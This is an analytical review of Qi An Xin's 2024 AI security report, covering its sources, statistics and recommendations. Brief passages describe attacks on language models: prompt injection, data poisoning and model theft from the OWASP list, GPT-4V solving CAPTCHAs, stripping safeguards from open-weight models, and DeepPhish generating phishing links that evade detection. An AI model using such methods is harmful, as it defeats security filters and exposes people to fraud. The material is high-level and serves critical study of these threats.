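# Qi An Xin's 2024 Artificial Intelligence Security Report

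## What is the report, who published it and why?

The *2024 Artificial Intelligence Security Report* surveys how criminals, hackers and states misuse artificial intelligence. The Chinese cybersecurity company Qi An Xin published it in early 2024, and Chinese media reported two figures from its opening summary: a 3,000% rise in deepfake fraud during 2023 and a 1,000% rise in AI-based phishing emails. The report is about 17 magazine pages long, and most of it consists of entries on twelve threats.

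A deepfake is an image, recording or video made or altered with AI so that a person seems to say or do something they did not. Phishing means sending messages that appear to come from a trusted sender to trick people into revealing secrets, sending money or opening harmful files. A large language model (LLM), such as the one behind ChatGPT, is an AI system trained on large amounts of text to write prose and code. An APT (advanced persistent threat) group is a skilled and patient hacking group, often backed by a state.

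### The company and its chairman

Qi An Xin (QAX), often spelled Qianxin in English-language sources, sells security products and services to government bodies and businesses, and its shares trade in Shanghai. In Qianxin's *2023 年年度股东大会会议资料* (2024), the papers for its May 2024 annual shareholders' meeting, the board reported revenue of 6.44 billion yuan for 2023, up 3.5% on the year before. Business customers accounted for 73% of revenue from the company's main operations, government bodies for 18%, and the police, prosecutors, courts and justice departments for the rest. Citing an industry association's study, the board put the company's share of the Chinese cybersecurity market at 9.83%, the largest of any firm.

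The company has ties to the state beyond having state customers. At the Beijing Cybersecurity Conference in June 2024, Li Ligong, general manager of the state-owned group China Electronics, described Qi An Xin as his group's cybersecurity platform. His speech appears in Qianxin's *2024 北京网络安全大会专刊* (2024), the company magazine's special issue on the conference.

The company's threat intelligence center is particularly relevant here. It collects information about who is attacking whom, and with what tools, and publishes regular reports on hacking groups, ransomware and criminal gangs. Two of these reports contain first-hand work on attacks that outsiders rarely see. The report on the first half of 2024 described unidentified groups targeting Chinese organisations in new energy, low-orbit satellites, AI and aerospace (Qianxin, 2024). The full-year report traced a group that had planted malicious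 code in China's largest online community for IT workers (Qianxin, 2025).

The summary of the 2024 Artificial Intelligence Security Report credits the center with finding that several state-backed APT groups had used AI in more than ten cyberattacks, but the report does not list those attacks. The closest match in the body is a February 2024 notice from Microsoft and OpenAI about state hackers who were trying out LLMs for basic scripting and technical help. Nearly all the other cases also come from outside the company: from universities, foreign security firms, the FBI and the press. The report is therefore mainly a review of other people's findings, with commentary by Qi An Xin.

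Qi Xiangdong, the company's chairman, is a member of the national committee of the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference. This body advises the government and meets every March alongside the national legislature, in what are known as the "two sessions". Its members submit policy proposals, and one of Qi's for 2024 concerned AI and security. He is also a vice-chairman of the All-China Federation of Industry and Commerce.

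### Title, contents and purpose

Qianxin (2024) printed the report in the March 2024 issue of its in-house magazine, which has a print run of 4,500 copies. The full title there is 人工智能安全报告——想像与现实：人工智能恶意使用的威胁, or "Artificial Intelligence Security Report: Imagination and Reality: The Threat of Malicious Use of AI". Elsewhere, the company adds the year 2024 to the title. No individual author's name appears on the report.

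After a summary of the main points, the report has six parts:

1. **The definition of AI.** The authors separate "weak" AI, which performs a specific task, from "strong" AI, which could take on any intellectual task, and they think LLMs may lead to the strong kind.
2. **AI as a cause of technological change.** This part covers benefits such as higher productivity and better decisions. It also cites a survey of security chiefs by the software company Splunk, in which 35% of companies had adopted some form of generative AI.
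3. **The risk of misuse.** The starting point is a survey of 301 business leaders and academics by MIT Technology Review Insights, who worried most about AI falling into the wrong hands.
4. **The threats that come with the spread of AI.** This is by far the longest part and contains the twelve entries. In most of them the authors set a passage on what people imagine against a passage on what had actually happened, hence the subtitle.
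5. **A summary of the current situation.** It takes up less than a page.
6. **Recommended countermeasures.** The authors address the security industry, regulators, government bodies and businesses, and ordinary internet users in turn.

According to its introduction, the 2024 Artificial Intelligence Security Report aims to examine how attackers use AI to strengthen their methods, get past defences and succeed more often, and to discuss how to protect networks and data in response. It urges regulators, security firms and other organisations to embrace AI while assessing it carefully. It also calls for regulation to keep pace with AI, comparing late regulation to boarding a train before buying a ticket, and repeats the familiar observation that people tend to overestimate the effects of new technologies in the short term and underestimate them in the long term.

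The summary has a more urgent tone. In it, Qi An Xin describes the threat from AI as imminent and calls on the whole industry to start a programme of AI-based cyber defence. A reader who saw only the summary would not expect the many reservations in part four.

### When it came out

The report was probably released in February 2024. The board gave that date in the papers for the shareholders' meeting, where it also called the report the first of its kind in China. The date fits an investor notice of 1 March, in which the company said it had "recently released" the report, according to Gelonghui Finance's *Qianxin (688561.SH): "Rocky" now has mature AI image and video counterfeiting capabilities*. The magazine's article on a product launch, also of 1 March, describes the report as just out.

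The report's contents narrow the range of possible release dates further. One entry relies on a story that the news agency AFP ran on 10 February, so Qi An Xin cannot have finished the report before then. The Chinese New Year holiday began that day and lasted about a week, so the company most likely released the report in the second half of February.

One source, editor Li Jianping's letter at the front of the March magazine, instead places the report's release during the two sessions, which opened on 4 March. But the letter's dates are unreliable. It is dated 1 March but describes an event of 20 March, and it puts the 1 March product launch after the report's release, which rules out a release during the sessions. Continuing press coverage may have added to the confusion. *《2024人工智能安全报告》:2023年AI深度伪造欺诈增长30倍* (奇欣, 2024), an article credited to a Chinese telecoms newspaper, still presented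 the report as recent news in mid-March.

It is unclear whether Qi An Xin has issued another edition since. Its March 2025 magazine carried a feature on AI security at that year's sessions and an item on a 2024 data security report, which is a different publication (Qianxin, 2025). The threat intelligence center's half-yearly and annual reports are also a separate series.

### What the company was selling

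On 1 March 2024, Qi An Xin launched a package of services for organisations that build or use AI models. The package included an assessment service, a software tool for testing LLMs before release, and a security framework. The framework sets out how attackers might target a model at each stage of its life, from the handling of training data to daily operation, and what to do about it.

The assessment service covers 17 categories of risk, including prompt injection (text that tricks a model into following an attacker's instructions), the poisoning of training data, and hallucination, where a model produces false statements. Eight of the 17 correspond to entries in a list of ten LLM security risks from OWASP, an organisation for application security. The 2024 Artificial Intelligence Security Report reproduces the same list in its entry on the risks of LLMs themselves. Qianxin also cited the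 report in its article on the launch, for the view that the industry gives far too little attention to these risks.

Qi Xiangdong made a related case to the government. His proposal for the two sessions was about developing what he called "AI plus security", and it had three strands:

- On the supply side, he wanted leading companies in each industry to form research alliances with security firms.
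- On the demand side, he asked for support like that which China gave to electric and other new-energy vehicles. Firms that develop "AI plus security" products would receive government funds, subsidised loans or research projects, and firms that use them would receive subsidies.
- On training, he wanted companies and universities to prepare more specialists together.

Qi An Xin would stand to gain from the demand-side measures both as a developer of such products and as a seller to customers with a subsidy to spend.

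Qi's public case closely matched the report, in places almost word for word, including on "killer robots" and the military uses of AI. In the report's summary, Qi An Xin itself predicts that malicious use of AI will grow rapidly over the next ten years and pose serious political, cyber, physical and military threats. Later, the report attributes the same prediction to "the industry generally". The press coverage of Qi's proposal, which the magazine reprinted, attributes it to unnamed professionals. A reader could take these for three independent forecasts, but nothing indicates that they are.

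On 20 March Qi An Xin put a new version of its QAX-GPT "security robot" software on general sale. The software, which the company first presented in August 2023, uses an LLM to sort through security alerts, investigate incidents and assign repair tasks to staff. According to the company, it assesses alerts more than 60 times as fast as a person and misses 5% as many real threats.

Much of the report's advice to government bodies and businesses matches something in this range:

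| Advice in the report | What Qi An Xin offered |
|---|---|
| Deploy an AI security framework, testing tools and assessment services | The framework, tool and service that it launched on 1 March 2024 |
| Stop staff from leaking sensitive data to LLMs, and trace any leak to a person | Large Model Guard, a product from 2023 |
| Deploy tools that detect deepfakes | Image and video detection on its "Rocky" platform |
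| Use defensive AI against malicious AI | The QAX-GPT security robot |

The match in the first row is nearly exact, and 奇欣's article passed the same advice on to newspaper readers. Elsewhere in the magazine, the company's research center describes Large Model Guard in much the same words as the report's recommendation. For the "Rocky" entry, the English headline of the investor notice mentions "counterfeiting" capabilities, which is probably a mistranslation of a term for detecting fakes. At the June conference, the company's staff presented a system that recognises fake images and videos. In the notice, the company went straight from the report's warning about deepfakes to its own technology.

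### How much the commercial interest matters

Qi An Xin treated the report as part of its product news: in the shareholder papers, the board mentions it under the heading "AI + security", between the QAX-GPT robot and the March launch. The board also counts that business among its products with "high growth potential", and partly attributes slow growth in 2023 to tight local government budgets. Qi An Xin therefore has good reason to want customers to worry about a new kind of threat.

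This commercial interest probably affected the choice of material for the summary, where the most alarming figures appear without their sources, but it is less clear that it distorted the individual entries. The report concludes that AI adds almost nothing to existing methods of guessing passwords, and that nobody had yet observed the fully AI-driven malware that people imagine. Neither conclusion helps to sell AI defences. Some of the advice also has no obvious commercial value to the company, such as the suggestion that ordinary users turn on two-factor authentication or use encrypted messaging apps like Signal.

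Some claims are also easier to check than others. Where the report cites a named university experiment or a named company's study, readers can check the original, regardless of what Qi An Xin hoped to sell. The claim about more than ten AI-assisted attacks by state-backed groups rests on Qi An Xin's own monitoring, and readers can't verify it without the names of the groups or the dates of the attacks. The threat intelligence center's record makes the claim plausible, but it deserves less weight than the cases with a public source.

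## How does the report classify AI threats, and what does it recommend?

Qi An Xin classifies AI threats by what AI changes about an attack and by the kind of harm that follows.

### Two effects and four domains

Qi An Xin's 2024 Artificial Intelligence Security Report divides AI threats into existing threats that AI can amplify and new ones that it can introduce. AI amplifies a threat when it takes over steps that used to require a lot of time and skill, so that a familiar attack becomes easier to carry out and reaches more people. Its examples are phishing and social engineering, which means manipulating people into revealing information or giving access. New threats arise because AI can do things that people could not do before, and because AI models have weaknesses that attackers can exploit.

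The report does not assign each of the twelve threats to one of these effects. In the newspaper article on the report, 奇欣 gives phishing and malware as examples of amplified threats, and deepfakes and automated attacks as examples of new ones.

The harm can occur in four domains. Cyber threats include phishing, ransomware and attacks that flood a website with traffic. Physical threats arise where AI controls machines such as drones, cars and medical devices, because someone who corrupts its data can injure people. Political threats come from false content that misleads the public. Military threats come from autonomous weapons and from AI that helps armies choose and reach targets. The domains overlap. For example, a hacker may damage a physical plant for a political purpose.

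Much of this scheme appears in an older report, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018). Brundage and colleagues expected AI to expand existing threats, introduce new ones and change the typical character of attacks, making them more effective, more finely targeted and harder to trace. They grouped the threats under digital, physical and political security. Qi An Xin left out the change in character and made military threats a separate domain, whereas Brundage and colleagues discussed autonomous weapons under physical security.

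A second forerunner is *Malicious Uses and Abuses of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), by the security company Trend Micro, the UN crime research institute UNICRI and the EU's police agency, Europol. It also mentions digital, physical and political threats, but it mainly distinguishes using AI to commit a crime from attacking somebody else's AI system. Qi An Xin's report does not make this distinction, so it lists an attack on a self-driving car's camera alongside an AI-written phishing email.

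One passage in Qi An Xin's report almost certainly comes from the 2020 report, directly or through a text that copied it. The passage describes DeepExploit, a tool for automated hacking tests, and has a stray "23" after the name of an algorithm, where the 2020 report has footnote 23. Both reports also shorten the algorithm's name to AC3 instead of the usual A3C. Qi An Xin names neither of the two earlier reports and includes no list of sources.

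### The twelve threats

Most entries describe a technique and give cases, and ten of the twelve end by contrasting imagination with reality. The table summarizes the report's conclusions about the reality.

| | Threat | Domains | Reality verdict, early 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deepfakes | Political, cyber, military | In active use for fraud and politics, and growing |
| 2 | Criminal LLMs | Cyber, political | Early stage; some may be scams |
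| 3 | Automated attacks | Cyber, physical | Mostly proofs of concept |
| 4 | AI weapons | Military, physical | More and more countries exploring them |
| 5 | Risks of LLMs themselves | None given | **No verdict** |
| 6 | Malware | Cyber | Some AI-written parts; no fully AI-driven malware seen |
| 7 | Phishing emails | Cyber | Better in tests; real effect unclear |
| 8 | Password guessing | Cyber | Negligible gain over older tools |
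| 9 | CAPTCHA solving | Cyber | AI is able; OpenAI's restrictions limit use |
| 10 | Social engineering | Political, cyber | Many real cases and real harm |
| 11 | Fake content and activity | Political, cyber | **No verdict** |
| 12 | Attacks on hardware sensors | Cyber, physical | Weakness proven; no malicious attack reported |

The verdicts can't serve as a ranking because they are based on different criteria. The report judges social engineering by how much harm criminals have done, CAPTCHA solving by what a model can do, and password guessing by whether AI improves on older software.

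### Password guessing: a worked example

The entry on password guessing shows the method well, because its case and its verdict point in opposite directions.

Websites normally store a scrambled form of each password, called a hash. Someone who steals the hashes can scramble guesses in the same way and look for a match. Trend Micro, UNICRI and Europol explain that traditional tools such as HashCat start from a dictionary of common passwords and try variations, such as "p4ssw0rd" for "password". PassGAN instead uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one neural network produces examples and another tries to tell them apart from real ones. After training on leaked passwords, PassGAN produces guesses that resemble the passwords people choose.

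Qi An Xin's example is a 2023 test of PassGAN by Home Security Heroes, a US start-up, on 15.68 million passwords from RockYou, a collection leaked in 2009. PassGAN cracked 51% of common passwords within a minute, 65% within an hour, 71% within a day and 81% within a month. Under "imagination", Qi An Xin writes that GANs seem able to handle many tasks and should bring a large improvement. Under "reality", it writes that PassGAN offers a negligible improvement over dictionary-based tools that have been refined for years. It thinks GANs would be better used for something more complex.

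The test can't settle the question because Qi An Xin gives no result for a traditional tool on the same passwords. Such a tool might also crack half of them within a minute. The percentages mainly show how weak the passwords were.

But Qi An Xin gives no measurements for its own verdict either, and there is some evidence against it. Trend Micro, UNICRI and Europol cite research from 2019 in which adding PassGAN's guesses to HashCat's matched 51% to 73% more passwords than HashCat alone. (That 51% is a relative gain and is unrelated to the 51% cracked within a minute.) The result supports AI as a supplement to the older tools but does not show that it beats them. "Negligible" therefore looks too strong. The entry's advice to use passwords that are hard to guess and turn on multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, holds either way.

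### CAPTCHA solving and vehicle sensors

A CAPTCHA is a test that websites use to keep out automated programs, for example by asking visitors to pick out the pictures with a pedestrian crossing. Qi An Xin describes unCAPTCHA, a system that used speech recognition to get past the audio version of Google's test until Google changed the test. The company also cites an October 2023 test in which GPT-4V, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that can process images, could solve most of the difficult CAPTCHAs then in public use.

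The report envisions that AI could severely weaken nearly all CAPTCHAs, and concludes that lack of ability no longer stops AI from solving them. OpenAI blocks its model from doing so, and because the model runs in the cloud under OpenAI's control, attackers would struggle to evade the block for long.

This overlooks the criminals' own tools. In 2020, Trend Micro, UNICRI and Europol found XEvil 4.0, a CAPTCHA solver based on neural networks, for rent on Russian forums at 4,000 rubles a week, then about $54. OpenAI's block also has no effect on models that people can download and modify. The report seems to acknowledge this when it adds that more effort is needed on privately owned and open-source models, though that is an odd remark in a report on misuse.

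The entry on hardware sensors covers cars and drones that use AI to interpret camera and radar data. In the main case, from 2021, researchers at the University of California, Irvine designed a patch to lay on the road. It looks like dirt to a driver, but its pattern misleads the AI model that keeps the car in its lane. The patch could make a car running OpenPilot, an open-source driver assistance system, leave its lane within one second, while drivers need 2.5 seconds on average to take over.

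Qi An Xin concludes that research has proved the weakness and that faulty AI has already caused accidents, but that nobody had reported a malicious attack of this kind. It suggests that attackers see no profit in one and that too few vulnerable vehicles are on the road. Lack of profit could reasonably explain why criminals haven't attacked, but terrorists and hostile states might want a crash for its own sake. Brundage and colleagues listed terrorists using autonomous vehicles to cause crashes as a plausible scenario.

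### AI weapons and the Pentagon figure

Lethal autonomous weapons can select and attack targets without a human decision. Qi An Xin warns that such weapons could kill indiscriminately, that hackers could turn them against their owners, and that tampered data could lead an army into disastrous decisions. As an example, it cites a February 2024 AFP story about Israeli forces in Gaza using AI-driven gun sights, as well as drones that detect people and map tunnels. The example, as Qi An Xin describes it, does not include a weapon that chose a human target by itself.

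The report's reality verdict consists of a general trend and one figure, which also appears in its description of the military domain. According to the report, the US Defense Department planned about $245.7 billion of AI-related cybersecurity investment for fiscal 2024, including $67.4 billion for cyber IT and electronic warfare.

The $245.7 billion figure can't be right as described. It would be 29% of the department's entire budget request for that year, which was $842 billion, including about $13.5 billion for cyberspace activities and $1.8 billion for AI. In the same magazine's news pages, Qi An Xin puts the planned fiscal 2025 cybersecurity budget of all US federal civilian agencies at $13 billion. The figure may be the mislabeled total for a much wider category of military spending, but Qi An Xin names no source, so it is best disregarded.

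### The two entries without a verdict

The entry on fake content and activity covers AI-written news, social media bots and false accounts. Its cases are a mixed group:

- CounterCloud, which *Wired* magazine described in August 2023, was an anonymous developer's demonstration of a propaganda machine. It wrote rival versions of news articles and invented journalists with names and portraits, all for less than $400 a month.
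- The Indian army built a chatbot that poses as an attractive woman, in order to test whether soldiers would give away secrets. This is a training tool and not a malicious use at all.
- Attackers created LinkedIn accounts with AI-generated portraits, according to reports from 2019, and used them for spying.

Only the LinkedIn case is a real attack, so a verdict like those in the other entries might have been that fakes were cheap to make but that there was little evidence of their effect. Brundage and colleagues wrote in 2018 that it was unclear how far political bots succeed in shaping public opinion, but Qi An Xin does not address the question of effect.

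The entry on the risks of LLMs themselves has no domain label and no passage on imagination. It consists mainly of two tables from OWASP. One is a matrix that sorts threats by the stage of a model's life and by what an attacker could damage, and the other lists the ten LLM risks.

Several of the ten are ways to attack a model. Attackers can use prompt injection, poison the training data, overload the model with requests, exploit weak components from suppliers, or steal the model. Other risks come from careless design, for instance when a developer connects the model to insecure plug-ins, gives it more permissions than it needs, or passes its output to other software unchecked. The list also includes models that reveal confidential data in their answers and users who trust the answers too much.

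The report's description of this list includes insufficient sandboxing (a failure to isolate the model from other systems) and unauthorised code execution, but neither is among the ten items in the table. Both probably come from an early draft of OWASP's list.

The only case in the entry is a leak at Samsung. In the spring of 2023, the company let engineers in its semiconductor division use ChatGPT to fix source code. In three incidents over less than a month, staff leaked sensitive information, including the code of a new program and notes from internal meetings. No attacker was involved. The leak is also a poor example of the OWASP list, because staff disclosed secrets to the model, while the nearest item on the list is about a model that discloses secrets to its users.

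Even so, later evidence gives some support to the summary's claim that the industry paid too little attention to these risks. Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues, in *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, counted 2,130 newly disclosed vulnerabilities in AI-related software in 2025, 34.6% more than the year before. The count comes from a company that sells security products, and part of the increase may be because more AI software was in use.

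### Advice to four audiences

Qi An Xin asks the security industry to red-team AI systems (attack them to find flaws), report those flaws responsibly, and build tools to defend against AI-based attacks. It also asks researchers to develop proofs of concept and track real cases of misuse.

The report recommends that regulators set up a platform for sharing news of incidents, consider limits on the publication of AI research, and monitor where AI hardware, software and data go. It recommends that government bodies and businesses train their staff, run drills that simulate AI attacks, and deploy the kinds of tools that Qi An Xin sells.

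The report gives ordinary users ten pieces of advice, such as using a password manager, installing updates and making backups. All ten are sensible, but none mentions AI. The report describes a fraud in which criminals cloned a chief executive's voice, but it does not suggest the obvious defence of calling back on a known number.

Much of the advice to the industry and to regulators closely follows the 2018 report:

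| Qi An Xin, 2024 | Brundage and colleagues, 2018 |
|---|---|
| Red teaming should be a top priority for AI developers, especially in critical systems | Recommended this in nearly the same words |
| AI may need its own process for confidential reports of vulnerabilities | Asked whether it should have one |
| Consider delaying or withholding some research, and assess risks before publication | Asked whether this might be appropriate, or premature |
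| Consider "central access", where customers use a model only through its provider's platform | Asked whether this could limit misuse, and for how long |
| Create and share regimes that favour safety and security | Asked whether to share some research only with trusted organisations |
| Monitor AI hardware, software and data | Asked when it would be feasible and appropriate to monitor hardware, talent, code and data |

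The item on sharing looks like a mistranslation. Brundage and colleagues used "sharing regimes" to mean arrangements for sharing research selectively, but the Chinese text calls for regulators to share the regimes themselves.

Qi An Xin lists these items as recommendations, with fewer reservations than Brundage and colleagues, who presented most of them as open questions and wrote that they did not want to make specific proposals that might prove unworkable.

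Qi An Xin's recommendations match the 2020 report's less closely. Riehle (2021), in *Report on Malicious Uses and Abuses of Artificial Intelligence*, summarises the 2020 advice as a call to use AI against crime and to fund more research on defensive technology. Qi An Xin also wants defenders to use AI, but most security companies want the same.

### Should researchers hold back some of their work?

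The most contestable recommendation is that regulators consider whether researchers should delay or withhold some results. Qi An Xin argues that openly publishing new capabilities gives attackers more powerful tools.

The case for restraint rests on how quickly AI spreads. Brundage and colleagues noted that others often reproduce a new algorithm within days or weeks, and that many papers come with source code. They also cited a precedent in computer security, where researchers who find a serious flaw usually keep it quiet until the developer has had time to fix it.

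The argument is stronger for finished models than for papers. The Tsinghua University report *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响* (鲁, 肖 and colleagues, 2026) covers the misuse of AI by terrorists, criminals and other non-state groups. It discusses models whose weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) are free to download. Users can remove the safeguards from such a model, and its developer can no longer see what they do with it or take it back.

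But openness lets researchers check and build on one another's work, and secrecy may not stop the most dangerous attackers. Brundage and colleagues doubted that limits on the spread of code could fully succeed, because some people would ignore them and well-funded groups could steal the code. They also warned that companies might use misuse as an excuse for secrecy when their real motive is competition. 鲁 and colleagues add that closed models can concentrate power in a few large firms without ending misuse.

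Qi An Xin's recommendations on publishing research are hard to reconcile. The company tells security researchers to produce proofs of concept for malicious uses of AI, the kind of work a regulator worried about publication would want to examine first. It also proposes new bodies to assess research before release, but gives no criteria for what they should hold back or for how long. It concedes that central access can't meet every commercial need.

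鲁 and colleagues would set restrictions capability by capability, a narrower policy that seems easier to defend. Developers could freely release general reasoning or programming help, but would restrict models with a proven ability to assist with chemical or biological weapons. They could also widen access in stages and delay releasing weights while safety research catches up. This would leave most research unrestricted, though someone would still have to judge which capabilities are dangerous.

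### What the classification leaves out

The scheme has no category for harm that AI systems cause without a malicious user. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, warns that AI systems can behave badly even when nobody is attacking them. A report on malicious use may reasonably exclude such cases, and Brundage and colleagues did so explicitly, while calling some of the excluded dangers real and urgent. Qi An Xin's report does not explicitly exclude them, and it includes accidents such as the Samsung leak and crashes caused by faulty driving software. Its summary also warns of military AI that acts unpredictably and kills civilians.

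Qi An Xin's report also omits biological and chemical weapons, although they clearly fall under malicious use. 鲁 and colleagues treat them as one of four main areas of misuse by non-state groups. They cite a 2025 study from the research organisation RAND, in which three AI models from 2024 gave fairly accurate technical guidance on recreating a dangerous virus. The International AI Safety Report 2026, backed by more than 30 countries, covers biological weapons as well as deepfakes and cyberattacks, according to Security Management's *New International AI Safety Report Spotlights Emerging Risks*. Much of this evidence appeared after early 2024, but OpenAI had already published tests in 2023 of whether GPT-4 could help with such weapons.

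The report's other large gap is government surveillance. Brundage and colleagues included it in their political domain and worried most about authoritarian states, where AI could make it cheap to monitor individuals and identify the leaders of opposition groups. Qi An Xin's political domain covers false content and fraud, but not states' use of AI against their own citizens.

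## Where do the deepfake and phishing figures come from, and how did they spread?

The figure of a 3,000% rise in deepfake fraud comes from Onfido, a British company that checks people's identities online. It refers to attempts that Onfido detected, not to successful fraud. The source of the figure of a 1,000% rise in AI phishing emails is unknown. The summary of the 2024 Artificial Intelligence Security Report gives both figures without a source, and they spread in China unsourced.

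### What Onfido counted

A bank that opens accounts online may ask new customers for a picture of an identity document and a selfie or short video. Onfido's software then checks that the document is genuine and that the face belongs to a real person who is present. Fraudsters try to get past the face check with masks, recordings or deepfakes.

Onfido (2023) announced a "31X" increase in deepfakes between 2022 and 2023. It used data on more than 1,000 client businesses from September 2022 to September 2023, adjusting for the mix of clients and industries. Onfido attributed the rise to AI tools that are easy to find and use. According to TNW's *Deepfake fraud attempts are up 3000% in 2023* (2023), the most common tools are face-swapping apps, the simplest of which crudely paste one face over another.

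A deepfake that fooled the software would normally not be counted, because Onfido would have taken it for a real customer. The count also doesn't measure money lost. The $3.9 billion in the announcement is Onfido's estimate of the fraud of all kinds that it prevented. The announcement gives no separate figure for China.

Better detection may explain part of the rise. In the same announcement, Onfido said its new Fraud Lab had helped improve its detection of biometric fraud ninefold in six months. Software that catches more fakes will produce a higher count even if the number of attempts stays the same. Onfido did not say whether it had corrected for this.

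The figure also has little to do with the cases in Qi An Xin's entries on deepfakes and social engineering, which include:

- a fake video from March 2022 in which Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, appeared to announce a surrender
- an FBI warning from June 2023 about criminals who turn people's social media photos into fake sexual images and demand money
- automated calls in January 2024 that imitated President Biden's voice and told voters in New Hampshire to stay away from the primary election
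- a 2019 fraud in which criminals cloned the voice of a German chief executive and persuaded the head of a British subsidiary to transfer about $240,000.

None of these involved an online identity check, so Onfido's data would not have included them. Yet Qi An Xin cites the figure when judging how real the threat of social engineering is, right after writing that fake audio and video had caused actual harm.

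Other numbers in that entry have similar problems. Under voice cloning, Qi An Xin cites $2.6 billion of losses to impostor scams in the United States in 2022, but such scams don't require AI. It also cites a study by the security company McAfee in which about a quarter of people worldwide had experienced an AI voice scam, though many of them could not have known whether the voice was artificial.

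### How large is a 3,000% rise?

An increase of 3,000% adds 30 times the starting amount, so the result is 31 times as large, and the two multiples are easy to confuse. Entrust, the American security company that bought Onfido in April 2024, has published two versions of the same passage. One gives a rise of 3,100% and the other gives 3,000%, and only 3,000% matches "31 times as many".

Onfido's announcement of a 3,000% rise in deepfake attempts from 2022 to 2023 does not give the starting count, so the rise could have been from 10 attempts to 310 or from 10,000 to 310,000. A later figure allows a rough estimate. Entrust's *Deepfake Attacks Strike Every Five Minutes* covers the year to August 2024, and one attack every five minutes comes to about 105,000 in a year. If the 2023 count was no higher than that, the 2022 count was at most about 3,400. This assumes that the company counted the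 same way throughout, which may not be true. But the estimate suggests that deepfakes were rare in 2022, since Onfido handled millions of checks a year.

Even in 2023, more than 80% of attacks on the face check used a simpler method, in which the fraudster filmed a screen playing a video.

### How the figure reached Qi An Xin

Qi An Xin probably took the figure from an American trade publication rather than directly from Onfido. SC Media's *Deepfakes will hurt 30% of organizations' trust in biometrics by 2026* appeared in early February 2024, shortly before the report. The article presents the Onfido figure as recent data on the growing threat from deepfakes. It also explains "injection attacks", in which an attacker bypasses the physical camera and uses tools such as virtual cameras to feed images straight into the system's data stream. Qi An Xin's passage on Onfido makes both points in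 nearly the same words but does not cite the article.

The Chinese version differs in three ways:

- **"Attempts" became fraud.** SC Media wrote of deepfake fraud attempts, and Qi An Xin of deepfake fraud.
- **A comparison disappeared.** SC Media cited research by the consulting firm Gartner, which found that injection attacks had tripled in 2023 but that holding a mask or video up to the camera was still more common. Qi An Xin kept only the growing use of injection attacks.
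- **The conclusion became much stronger.** Qi An Xin added that face recognition was facing collapse. Gartner (2024), whose forecast was the subject of SC Media's article, predicted only that by 2026, 30% of enterprises would no longer consider such checks reliable "in isolation". Those companies might simply add a second check.

English-language sources also made mistakes. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents, which it warns does not represent its official views. An AI-generated entry there, *AI-Driven Deepfake Fraud Surges, Prompting Defensive Innovation* (2023), said the same attempts had caused significant financial harm, which Onfido had not measured. Biometric Update's *Onfido releases 2024 Identity Fraud Report and launches Fraud Lab* kept the word "attempts" but said digital forgeries rose fivefold in 2023. Onfido reported that they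 rose 18% that year and fivefold over a longer period.

### The other 3,000%: DeepPhish

The report's entry on phishing emails contains a second, unrelated 3,000% figure. The entry describes DeepPhish, an experiment by the security company Cyxtera. According to Qi An Xin, researchers trained an AI model to imitate the style and grammar of genuine emails, and the success rate of phishing rose by 3,000%, from 0.69% to 20.9%.

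The experiment did not involve writing emails or deceiving people. Correa Bahnsen (2018), in *DeepPhish Simulating Malicious AI*, presented it as a contest between two AI systems over web addresses. A phishing message usually contains a link to a fake website, and security software can often recognise the link as suspicious from its address alone. The researchers tested whether AI could produce addresses that the software would miss:

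1. They took about 1.1 million known phishing addresses from PhishTank, a public database.
2. By comparing domains, keywords and the look of the fake pages, they identified addresses that seemed to belong to the same attacker. They did this for two attackers.
3. They ran these addresses through Cyxtera's own detection software and noted which ones it missed. These were the "effective" addresses.
4. They trained a neural network on the effective addresses. It learned to write similar ones, character by character.
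5. They attached the results to the domains of websites that the attacker had already hacked, and ran the new addresses through the same software.

| | Attacker 1 | Attacker 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original addresses | 1,009 | 102 |
| Share that the software missed | 0.69% | 4.91% |
| Share missed after using DeepPhish | 20.90% | 36.28% |
| Ratio | 30.3 | 7.4 |

A patent by Correa Bahnsen, Torroledo Pena and colleagues also treats an address as effective if it avoids detection. The percentages therefore measure how often one company's filter failed, and people might have ignored every link.

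For the first attacker, the increase is about 2,930%, which rounds to 3,000%. But the software missed only seven addresses, 0.69% of 1,009. If it had missed eight, the ratio would have been about 26 instead of 30. The increase for the second attacker, which Qi An Xin leaves out, was much smaller.

Qi An Xin also omits how the experiment ended. According to SecurityWeek's *DeepPhish Project Shows Malicious AI is Not as Dangerous as Feared*, Cyxtera's defenders retrained their software to account for DeepPhish, and the new version reduced the attack's success. The 20.9% therefore applies only to software that had not yet adapted. Correa Bahnsen concluded that AI-based defences would always beat AI-based attacks. His company sold such defences, and the claim goes too far because attackers can retrain too.

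### The 1,000% rise in phishing emails

The report gives the 1,000% figure only in its summary, which introduces both that figure and the 3,000% figure with "data show" but credits the next claim, about state-backed groups, to Qi An Xin's own threat intelligence center. Given this difference in wording, and since the 3,000% figure came from outside the company, the 1,000% figure probably did too.

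One possible source is a 2023 figure from SlashNext, an American email security company, which reported that phishing emails had risen by 1,265% since late 2022. Someone could have rounded this down and described the emails as AI-based because the period starts around ChatGPT's release in November 2022. But this link is only a guess, since the numbers don't match and SlashNext's figure covers phishing emails in general.

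It is also unclear how anyone could have counted phishing emails written by AI, since an email does not record whether a person or a model wrote it. Sometimes a criminal leaves a chatbot's stock phrase in the text, or an AI provider finds the request in its logs. Otherwise an analyst has to judge by style, but a good writer or a translation program can also produce a fluent email. A rise in phishing after the launch of ChatGPT would be consistent with criminals using it, but would not prove that they did.

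The starting count is also a problem here. A 1,000% rise means 11 times as many emails as in 2022. ChatGPT was available for only about a month of that year, so there were probably very few AI-written phishing emails. If so, almost any use in 2023 would have produced a very large percentage increase.

Qi An Xin is much more cautious in the entry on phishing emails than in the summary. It expects AI to help attackers write convincing messages, gather personal details about their targets, and reach victims in other languages. Under "imagination", it describes an endless supply of credible emails and a large increase in victims. Under "reality", it says that AI seemed to make phishing somewhat more effective in researchers' tests, but that real attackers may work differently and the effect still needed to be assessed.

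The verdict and the 1,000% figure could both be correct, because phishing emails can become more numerous without becoming more effective. But if Qi An Xin had good evidence of an elevenfold rise in actual phishing, this verdict was the obvious place to cite it. The entry's only case is DeepPhish, which Correa Bahnsen presented four years before ChatGPT came out.

### How the figures spread in China

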